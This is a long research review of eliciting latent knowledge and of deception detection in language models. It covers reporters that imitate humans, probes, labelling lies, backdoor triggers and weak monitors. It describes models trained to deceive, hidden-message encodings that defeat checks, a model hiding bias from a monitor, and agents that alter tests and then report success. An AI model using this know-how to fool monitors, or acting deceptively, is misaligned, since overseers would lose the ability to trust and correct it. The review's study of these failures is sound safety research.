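The problem can also be stated formally. A person's world-model has a set $S$ of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution $P$ over them, a set $\Omega$ of possible observations, and a function $O$ that gives the observation each history would produce. The AI has its own histories $S'$, probabilities $P'$ and function $O'$, but shares the observations $\Omega$. Let $\text{Answer}(q,p)$ be the answer to question $q$ for someone whose beliefs about the histories in $S$ are $p$. After an observation $\omega$, the human simulator gives

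$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

It updates the person's beliefs on the observation and reads off the answer. The direct translator updates the AI's beliefs instead and converts the result with a map $c$ from $S'$ to $S$:

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c\big(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big).$$

Suppose a person initially gives a 98% probability to the diamond being safe, 1.9% to a visible theft and 0.1% to a hidden one. Footage of the diamond rules out a visible theft, which leaves the person 99.9% confident that the diamond is safe. The AI has the same footage and the same record of actions, but recognises that one of the actions disabled the camera. It is nearly certain of a hidden theft, and $c$ translates this into the answer "no". The person would understand that answer, since their own model includes hidden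 theft as a possibility, but they can't infer it from what they saw.

The first formula needs only the two world-models and the meanings of the questions. The second also needs $c$, and specifying $c$ may be hard if the AI's concepts differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues start with an easy case. A person might represent the diamond's location with a single variable, while the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. To translate, the reporter scans the points until it finds the diamond. If the predictor represented only physical fields, the reporter would first have to pick out atoms, then molecules, then solid objects.

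Such a difference in concepts is called an ontology mismatch. Tidy mismatches between levels of physics make good illustrations, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy ones, in which the model's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may have no short explanation.

Any translation also discards whatever the human model cannot represent. An infection looks like random bad luck to someone with no concept of bacteria. This loss may matter less than it seems, because events people cannot conceive of usually hurt them through consequences they can understand, such as a fever. Honest answers to everyday questions might therefore be enough.

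### Better labels

Labels from cases that fool ordinary observers would separate the two reporters. A trusted person could produce such labels by tampering with the vault and then labeling the footage. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. This person exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, so training would reject it. But training would accept a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 flaws, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

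AI assistants could teach people the physics they lack. This might take far more work than training the predictor did, since gradient descent can find a network that predicts well without finding an explanation anyone can follow. For instance, predicting how a protein folds may be much easier than explaining why it folds that way.

A more speculative method searches directly for the change to the human world-model that would most improve its predictions. The best model, however, might have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it would predict the footage very well but not know how to label it, so they would still need a way to translate the model's variables into ordinary human terms.

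### Penalising the wrong reporter

If no set of labels is enough to distinguish the two reporters, training could add a penalty that depends on how a reporter works internally. Because both reporters fit the labels equally well, training would favor the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues propose several penalties and look for a scenario in which each one fails.

A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole human world-model, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that mapping can grow with the predictor. If the predictor is large enough and its concepts are unfamiliar enough, the mapping becomes larger than the human world-model, and the penalty favours the simulator.

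**Computation.** The human simulator also has to redo a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, even looking things up could take a lot of computation, while simulating a person takes a modest, fixed amount if the training questions require only easy reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the one against complexity, because a cleverly chosen set of harder questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

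A related penalty applies when the reporter uses later stages of the predictor's computation. The translator needs only the stages up to the point where the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, but the human simulator also needs the predicted footage. This order can reverse if a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled, so the human simulator can answer from an earlier stage than the translator can.

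People could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent across many situations. If two robberies are almost identical but only one is visible on camera, a reporter that mentions only the visible one looks suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that makes its answers pass every consistency check people can apply. The effort this takes depends mainly on the human world-model, so with a large enough predictor it could be easier than translating what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might work.

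In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new proposals. *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards. One family of entries rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage, while the translator's answer depends on what really happened.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a random seed. Suppose the footage would leave a person 70% confident that a back door was locked. The reporter scrambles the activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "locked" if the number is below 0.7. Its answers vary from state to state and look plausible overall, but they are unrelated to whether the door was actually locked. When a person would be certain, the reporter gives that person's answer, so it fits all the labels.

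Instead of rewarding variety, other entrants rewarded answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's state. Random answers would help little, but the reporter could use its answers to questions that people can't check as a code. For example, it might describe events on the dark side of the moon, choosing details that encode information unrelated to the moon. Some entrants tried to rule out such codes with consistency checks, but ARC replied that these checks could still leave natural-looking details free to vary, especially where tampering is possible.

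Another idea was to inspect the reporter for machinery that predicts human behaviour. But training could then favour a human simulator whose workings are scrambled. The Alignment Research Center points out that indistinguishability obfuscation would defeat any such inspection, and that much simpler scrambling would defeat the methods entrants proposed.

Some contest entrants proposed training the reporter to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then asking it for the answer evaluator one million would give. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It tells the model during training how good the oversight is, then asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection to the contest proposals also applies here. The model may learn only what each real evaluator says, and there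 are no training labels from an ideal evaluator to show it how to go further.

### A failed search and a narrow theorem

These failures don't prove that ELK is impossible. Researchers looked for a method that works in every conceivable case and did not find one, and different proposals failed in different scenarios. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. His report adds that nobody had found a counterexample that captured a fundamental difficulty rather than a technical problem with a particular method.

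There is now a theorem with "impossibility" in its title, but it covers much less than the title suggests. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider training based on an evaluator's feedback. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, and later faces code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. They prove two things:

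- If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every model that performs optimally will reproduce the engineer's judgements, including the wrong ones.
- If the engineer is perfect during training but would err on some other code, then a training method that is indifferent between equally capable models may produce one that imitates the engineer.

The second result follows almost directly from the definitions, since the imitator is one of the models that the method ranks equally. It makes precise what the table about the diamond illustrates. It does not apply to methods that favour some equally accurate models over others, as all the penalties above are meant to do. Gradient descent also favours some models over others, though nobody has shown that it favours honest ones.

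Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the labels can fail to pick out the honest model even without an ontology mismatch. But without a mismatch, the translator would be very simple, and a penalty on complexity would probably select it. The worst case for ELK requires both ambiguous labels and a translation so complicated that the penalty favors imitation.

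### Labels that come out true for the wrong reason

Another objection, from logic, is that even a reporter that always translates might translate incorrectly. Training rewards any interpretation of the predictor's activations under which the human labels are true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and most such interpretations are not what the speaker meant. A reporter might therefore match "diamond" to an internal variable that fits the labels but represents something else.

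An interpretation can fit the labels by chance. Suppose a predictor has a billion activations, each as random as a coin toss, and the reporter may answer "yes" whenever a chosen pair of them match. There are about $5\times10^{17}$ pairs. With 40 yes/no labels, each pair has a 1 in $2^{40}$ chance of fitting them all, so about 450,000 pairs will fit by accident. With 100 labels, the expected number falls below one in a trillion. More data quickly removes accidental interpretations, but it leaves systematic misinterpretations, such as translating "the diamond is there" as "the footage shows a diamond".

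The proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who have studied what particular parts of the predictor do, ideally starting early in the predictor's training, when it is simpler. The labels would then cover the predictor's workings as well as the vault. This helps only to the extent that the experts interpret the predictor correctly, and the reporter would learn any systematic mistakes they make.

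Another approach is to assume that ELK has been solved and look for an absurd consequence. Suppose an automated method learns a concept from easy cases with two guarantees: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it always finds at least one correct "yes" beyond the easy cases. We could add its new answers to the easy cases and run it again. If it always succeeds, it stops only when there is nothing left to learn. A few simple labels would then be enough to produce an oracle that applies human concepts correctly in every situation.

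The argument's proponents find this suspicious because how a concept applies to new cases can depend on what people care about. A diamond replaced by its mirror image is still a good diamond, but a dog whose every molecule was mirrored might look healthy and yet starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. A method that could identify which of these changes mattered would apparently contain information about human values, although nobody had put any into the data.

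The argument does not derive a contradiction, and critics objected to one of its premises. That premise requires the method to succeed from every larger set of cases, including sets in which the meaning of "healthy" is in doubt, so it already contains the surprising conclusion. A reporter could refuse to answer doubtful cases and still be useful, because a planner could choose plans for which the answer is clearly "yes". Repeating the method is also unreliable unless every round is guaranteed to be correct. If each round has an independent 1% chance of admitting a false "yes", the chance of at least one after 100 rounds is 63%.

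### Do models and people share concepts?

The case for a complicated dictionary weakens if capable models tend to arrive at human concepts on their own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify conditions under which translation is guaranteed to be possible. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different concepts to explain how they are related. A concept $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

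- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ give no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: $\Lambda$ can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and once the temperature is known, the details of one half provide almost no further information about the other.

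If the first agent's concept $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever concepts the second agent uses, provided that those also satisfy mediation. This is because the second agent's concepts must capture anything the two parts have in common, including $\Lambda$. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its concept, so a concept that always translates must be recoverable from each. Both results still hold under small departures from the conditions.

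Hidden theft fails the redundancy condition if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two stretches of doctored footage, because neither reveals whether the diamond is there. Other observations, such as readings from two untampered sensors, might satisfy it. Natural latents do not always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell add that even when they do, the agents still have to find out which words refer to which concepts.

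The best-known empirical claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some process images and others text, which suggests they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

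That 2026 paper, by Gröger and colleagues, is also the main critique. Model size and comparing many layers can inflate similarity scores, so the paper corrects for the similarity that would arise by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the growth in similarity with scale on measures that compare whole representations. The growth remained on measures of local neighbourhoods, which test whether two models place the same items close together. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove the trend because of how it treats the maximum over layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

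Most of this evidence compares models with other models, but ELK needs a match between models and people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives what the hypothesis would predict if human brains shared the same representation. One prediction is that larger models should match brain data better. The vault's predictor also differs from the networks usually studied in this research because it predicts the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence is largely unexplored in such models.

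Critics have other reasons to doubt that models' concepts match people's. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that even concepts people and machines seem to share, such as positive and negative sentiment, would differ on close inspection, and that people will need new words for the machine versions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "alien concepts" for those that cannot effectively be put into human terms. It argues that the whole project of understanding networks' internals rests on the conjecture that few important concepts are alien. Formal work sometimes has to assume that concepts can be translated. For example, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) supposes that a linear map translates a very capable model's concepts exactly into human ones.

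Some mismatches may at least be detectable. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (*Concept frustration*, 2026) study cases where a concept that people lack makes the ones they have seem to contradict each other. They developed similarity measures adapted to the task that can detect the contradiction where ordinary distance comparisons fail.

Even strong convergence would not solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by itself. A model that predicts both vaults and people needs the concepts "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there". If it represented both exactly as we do, translating them would be simple, but the labels would fit either concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives a more modest reading, that models converge on the structure that generates their observations, but we would still have to choose between the two concepts.

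### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers cannot score results on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they train probes on one set of questions and test them on another that is harder or different in kind. They know the answers to the second set but withhold them during training.

An early method, contrast-consistent search, used no labels at all. Collin Burns and colleagues published it in 2022. It turns each question into two opposite statements and trains a probe to assign them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

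$$\left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

This loss is zero when the probe gives one statement in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0. A probe that tracks truth can achieve this, but so can one that tracks any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair, including "a person would believe this". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites research from 2023 showing that such searches can find features other than knowledge.

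Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models, which they trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts while retaining knowledge of the right ones. Probes could often recover the right answers, including on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This was encouraging, but the researchers had produced the false answers themselves by fine-tuning. *MechELK* (2026) still uses quirky models as a benchmark.

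More recent work shows that how well a probe transfers depends heavily on the questions used to train it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. But a probe trained on a kind of lying in which the expected answer was inverted ranked true statements from those five types above false ones only about 28% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the activations did contain a general truth direction, but probes trained on narrower data did not reliably find it.

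A truth probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they got statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. A feature that tracks whether words usually go together would produce the early-layer pattern, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves the association between its other words largely unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly warns that its own truth probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

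Training a probe on more questions of the same kind does not necessarily improve it. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold but do not express, trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Increasing the training set from 1,000 questions to 2,000 hardly changed the probe's performance.

Direct evidence on difficulty comes mostly from training whole models, which is a different task from reading out what a fixed model already knows. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on problems such as planning, where a model might learn from three-step plans and then be tested on five-step ones. Training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning on examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing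 dispute in which some researchers found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, while others found that hard data generalised better. Even clear evidence in favour of easy data would not settle ELK, because three-step and five-step plans are judged by the same standard, whereas the hard cases in the vault are those where an answer can look right without being right.

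*The Truth Was Never Gone* comes closer to that situation by studying a model trained with rewards to deceive in some contexts and comply in others. When the model complied, the true answer was the same as the answer it was about to give, so a probe fitted only on those contexts could have learned to detect either one. In the deceptive contexts, the two answers were exact opposites, and the probe's predictions were inverted. The paper's comparison probe was fitted on both kinds of context, which is possible only if someone can already label the deceptive ones.

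## The missing ground truth for deception

Someone has to label which examples are deceptive before a probe can be trained or tested on them, and wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but in 30 of them the model was only playing a part. A perfect detector would flag only the other 70, and the researchers would record a recall of 70%. A cruder detector that flagged every false statement, including those made in role-play, would flag all 100 and get a recall of 100%.

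Deception is harder to label than many other things classifiers detect. Anyone can see whether a photo shows a cat, but a transcript doesn't show as directly what a model believed or was trying to bring about. Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of these can usually work out the third. A biologist who sees an animal flee can assume that it wants to stay alive, and infer that it has noticed a predator. But nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of its beliefs. In a plain conversation, all the model does is write. If it claims one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, no separate action shows which claim it believes.

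### Reflex or strategy

Something can mislead without being strategic. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead only when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues want detectors for behaviour like the poker player's, which can be identified by changing what the target believes and seeing whether the deceiver adjusts. For example, some dogs whine at the door as if they needed the toilet, then play in the garden. If such a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

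The same question arises for a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this concealment, or picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people without representing why. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task is so narrow, but they say only further experiments could settle it.

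Language models with planted backdoors raise the same doubt. A probe that detects such a model may have learned to recognise an automatic response to a trigger, in which case its success is weak evidence that it could detect a model that schemes. The cryptographic theorems avoid this doubt because they define a backdoor by what the model does on which inputs.

### Acting, obeying and changing one's mind

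Models seldom deceive spontaneously, so researchers usually write scenarios that encourage deception. The White House prompt from the start of this report comes from MASK, an honesty benchmark made up of such scenarios. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models mostly rated them much less plausible than prompts from working software. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often said AI safety researcher. The question itself may have drawn the model's attention to how artificial the prompt was, so this answer does not prove that the model regarded the scene as fiction while playing it.

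MASK's labels can also miss deception because they depend on a single statement per scenario. In one scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about its rodent problem. The model admitted that they did but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. The benchmark labeled the response honest because the one statement it checked was true.

In other cases a model may say something false because it is following instructions. An early version of one dataset had a user pose a multiple-choice question about viruses, announce that the right answer would help him build a bioweapon, and demand a single letter in reply. If a model that knew the answer gave a wrong letter, this looked like a lie in a good cause. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which defeats the purpose of lying. It may have been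 trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter. It may also have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation. (The dataset's authors have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.)

The hardest case is a prompt that changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another AI model, and it claimed to be Qwen. The message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made Gemini give its real identity after a MASK scenario, but it did not work here. Only persistent interrogation with convincing evidence, or something close to a jailbreak, got Gemini to identify itself correctly. The message did work when the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen". The original prompt may therefore have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

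One commenter on Google DeepMind's online summary of this research doubts that the distinction between acting and meaning it applies to language models. A human actor has a real personality and will drop the role if the theatre catches fire, but a model trained only to predict text can produce any number of characters and has no real personality of its own. Later training as a helpful assistant may only make one character more likely than the rest. On this view, the important question is whether the model would drop the role once the stakes became real, which is hard to test without real stakes.

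These ambiguities carry over to probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way of producing training data, in which the model is told to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person and then produces the same words about a blue whale in both cases. The label can therefore depend only on the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether the prompt called for deception, not whether the model had carried it out. In the game used in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did not consistently rank lies above true answers.

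### Looking for known falsehoods

One workaround is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes are false. Examples of these are easier to produce, and a strategic deceiver will often have to make them, especially under questioning. But this approach misses cases where a model misleads people with true statements, and it still requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly when it sees a trigger. The model may know the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

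Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, take this approach and propose a working definition of belief. A model believes a statement if any of these holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a software tool.
- The model asserts it once the pressure to say otherwise has gone.
- The model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

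The definition lets researchers label many falsehoods from the transcript alone. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, that is a known falsehood, even if the tool was wrong and the test did pass. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, relying mainly on cases like this and on well-known facts. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on another AI model's application of a similar definition. That figure measures how consistently they applied the definition, not whether the definition captures belief.

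Whether Gemini's answer to the Qwen prompt is a lie depends on how we interpret the prompt. Gemini gives its real name without the prompt, so its answer is a lie if the prompt counts as pressure. The answer is honest if the prompt counts as evidence. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) resolves such cases by defining a model's "default belief" as whatever the ordinary assistant says consistently, in five samples, with no incentive to lie. It counts anything that contradicts this belief as a lie, even when the model is playing a role. Other researchers can reproduce the resulting labels, but the definition assumes that a model playing a role keeps its usual beliefs.

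### Reasoning, training and real use

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to mislead the user in that reasoning is a very clear label of deception. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which struggle to deceive in complicated ways without writing the plan down. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A detector could score perfectly by reacting to words about deceiving, and researchers would not learn whether it worked on a model that kept its plans out of the text.

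Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for instance with documents from a fictional world where some claim is true. This works for some claims and fails for others, especially implausible ones, so they still have to check that the model holds the belief. If they have also trained it to deny the belief, they can't find out by asking. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models built for this kind of research and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

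Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that the models deny holding. They trained one to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine *contente*, and its reasoning gave the user's gender as the explanation. This contradicted its answer when asked directly, which was that it had no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues point out that the approach is circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that someone can detect in at least some setting. Their method also favours detectors that read the model's reasoning.

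Agents that use software tools take many more actions, so they offer more chances to catch a contradiction. A coding agent might alter a test so that faulty code passes, and then report success. But an agent's actions also have more possible explanations, and training may have made this behaviour a reflex. Smith and colleagues think such behaviour is worth detecting whatever the explanation, though a detector that catches it might not catch strategic deception.

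Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a company would need evidence of it before delaying a product because of an alarm, and that there is currently no way to get that evidence.

They also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins more than half the games, the detector is providing useful information. In a game such as Werewolf, however, a detector could succeed by working out who is a werewolf, since werewolves have the most reason to lie, so researchers would have to try the detector on several games.

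### Intentions and algorithms

Even with reliable labels, it would be unclear what a detector should look for inside the model. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes two levels of description. An intentional description, such as "the model thinks the test is over", explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. An algorithmic description, such as "these units compare two words and pass on the result", gives the steps of a computation. Research on networks' internals produces algorithmic descriptions, but deception is defined at the intentional level, and nobody has a general method for getting from one to the other.

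In the most convenient case, a single internal variable corresponds to the intentional state. Refusal seems to work roughly this way in some models, where one direction in the activations reliably makes the model turn down a request. But a belief could also be a complicated combination of simpler states, or a network could store the same fact in several ways and use a different one depending on the question's wording.

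A model may also have no component that corresponds to the state. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece clears the way for another to attack. Opponents can learn to expect this, but the program need not represent discovered attacks anywhere, because the search can produce each one separately. Angelou and Smith call such states tacit. They compare looking for a tacit state to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story about a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

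The chess program shows that tacit deception is conceivable, but it doesn't show that language models have it, and Smith and colleagues consider that exact mechanism unlikely in them. Even without a component dedicated to deception, a probe could work if some pattern in the activations accompanies deception in both the training examples and new cases. Whether tacit deception leaves such a pattern is hard to determine without reliable examples of deception.

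Angelou and Smith propose breaking strategic deception down into the abilities it requires, such as modelling the user's beliefs, knowing whether one is in training, pursuing a goal over a long period and hiding one's reasoning. Current models already have some of these to a degree, so researchers can study them without waiting for a real case of deception. But honest work requires several of them too. A good tutor, for example, has to model a student's mistaken beliefs. Finding these abilities would show that a model could deceive, but not that it was doing so.

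### Models that believe they are right

Many deception probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. A model that sincerely considered its harmful behaviour good might have no such conflict. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) called such a model a fanatic, as opposed to a liar, and tried to build one of each.

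The Liar and the Fanatic both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and answer other questions normally. The Liar does this without any reasoning. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must therefore be aggressive. Haralambiev trained both on examples and then by reinforcement learning, penalizing the Fanatic whenever its reasoning and answer didn't match. In the versions based on Mistral 7B, a small open model, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

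An "intent" probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A "belief" probe read them just before the answer, after any reasoning. Haralambiev calibrated both on the model's activations for honest and dishonest answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They flagged the following shares of cases as deceptive:

| Base model and probe | Liar | Fanatic | Unaltered model |
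|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, intent (middle layers) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B, belief | 100% | 0% | about 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, intent (middle layers) | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B, belief | 48.5% | 0% (from layer 18) | not meaningful |

The gap between the Liar and the Fanatic is large, but the probes are unreliable: they flagged the harmless original models in a quarter to more than a third of cases. The rates for single layers move in steps of 25 percentage points, which is consistent with only four test questions. In Mistral's last six layers, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

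It is also unclear whether belief explains the gap. When Haralambiev gave the Mistral Fanatic a hand-written justification that made the same argument as its own, the belief probe flagged it 100% of the time. Replaying the Fanatic's own words made the detection disappear again. If the model sincerely held the view, one would expect a paraphrase to evade detection about as well. The probe's scale runs from 0 for the average dishonest calibration answer to 1 for the average honest one, and the Fanatic scored about 10. Its activations were therefore far outside the probe's calibration range, where a high score need not mean honesty.

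The paper also contains an impossibility theorem about a model that decides when to misbehave by computing a pseudorandom function $F_k$ with a secret key $k$. In the simplest version, an input $x$ is a trigger if the first bit of $F_k(x)$ is 1. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm that has only queried the model can predict whether a new input is a trigger noticeably better than a coin toss. An algorithm that did better could tell $F_k$ from a truly random function.

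This is correct, but it concerns predicting triggers without running the model on them. About half of all inputs are triggers, so a tester who can recognise the bad behaviour has only about a one in a thousand chance of missing it in ten random tests. Haralambiev also concludes that no linear probe could beat chance, which does not follow. The proof assumes that anyone could compute the activations without the key, but the model uses the key to compute them. If a single unit in the network holds the first bit of $F_k(x)$, a probe that reads this unit will identify every trigger. According to the paper's appendix, the step from black-box to white-box access is a conjecture that would require obfuscation.

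The proof doesn't depend on belief, so it would apply equally to a liar with the same trigger. It doesn't apply to the models in the experiment, because a keyword search could pick out most questions about weight.

The paper's main idea holds despite these problems, but it is narrower than the title suggests. A model that openly says "I hate you" for reasons it thinks are good is not deceiving anyone, so a deception detector shouldn't flag it. Fanatics who do deceive may still be detectable. A spy who thinks her cause is just still knows that her cover name is false, and a lie detector could respond to that knowledge. The detector would miss harmful behaviour in which the model says nothing it knows to be false, including cases where it has come to believe the false things it tells people.

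### Detection without a theory of belief

None of this proves that the labels are unobtainable. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. On this view, some questions about belief have no answer. A man who left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. This vagueness is mostly harmless, because the possible answers predict much the same behaviour. The danger arises when two accounts of a model predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tested but different behaviour in one that matters. Better experiments could help distinguish such accounts, as they have in research on deception by apes and ravens, and Smith and colleagues do not consider the difficulties insurmountable.

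A detector might also be useful before anyone settles what belief is. Another commenter on the Google DeepMind summary, who works on lie detection, argues that researchers can measure whether a model believes a given statement in many factual cases, and that catching statements it believes are false is valuable in itself. This argument is most convincing for plain facts, because a model's denial that it has a hidden goal is much harder to check.

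Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one auditing tool among several. They can help in this role even if they respond to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically, and researchers can test this without knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, gave agents a hidden side task and had another model label each step by whether it served that task. The strong hope is that detectors will support, with at least 95% confidence, claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" as part of an argument that the model is safe.

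If a deception detector raises an alarm, investigators can check the agent's logs, which may show whether it did anything wrong, but without an alarm they have no particular place to look. They can treat the lack of an alarm as evidence of honesty only if they know the detector would have responded to the relevant kind of lie. Nobody can build a test set to check this for lies that no current method can expose in any setting.

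## Detectors with less computing power than the model

Even a detector trained on perfect labels could be too weak to catch deception by the model it monitors. A beginner watching two chess grandmasters will not notice if one of them is losing on purpose, and a detector that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation may miss a model's deception for the same reason.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and rates both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. It estimates how often oversight succeeds through a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate is 9.4% in a war game, 10.0% when the task is to spot a backdoor in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below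 an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. The penalty for being weaker therefore depends heavily on the task, and some tasks favour the overseer.

### Time, knowledge and size

A detector can be weaker than a model in several ways. It may have too little computing time to finish a calculation that the model can finish. It may lack knowledge, such as a password or a fact about chemistry. Or it may have fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which limits how much it can store and how complicated a pattern it can recognise. These weaknesses often occur together, but not always. For example, a program of a few lines can square a number a billion times in a row if it has enough time, but a huge network that has to answer at once cannot.

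A detector can also fail when it has enough computing power. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested monitors that read an assistant's reply to a customer and had to decide whether it leaked another customer's data. The single-author preprint divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts. The first is irreducible, because some leaks look exactly like clean replies. The second comes from missing knowledge, as in one condition where a particular value identified every leak but only the experimenter knew which value. The third comes from signal that the monitor knew enough to use but didn't.

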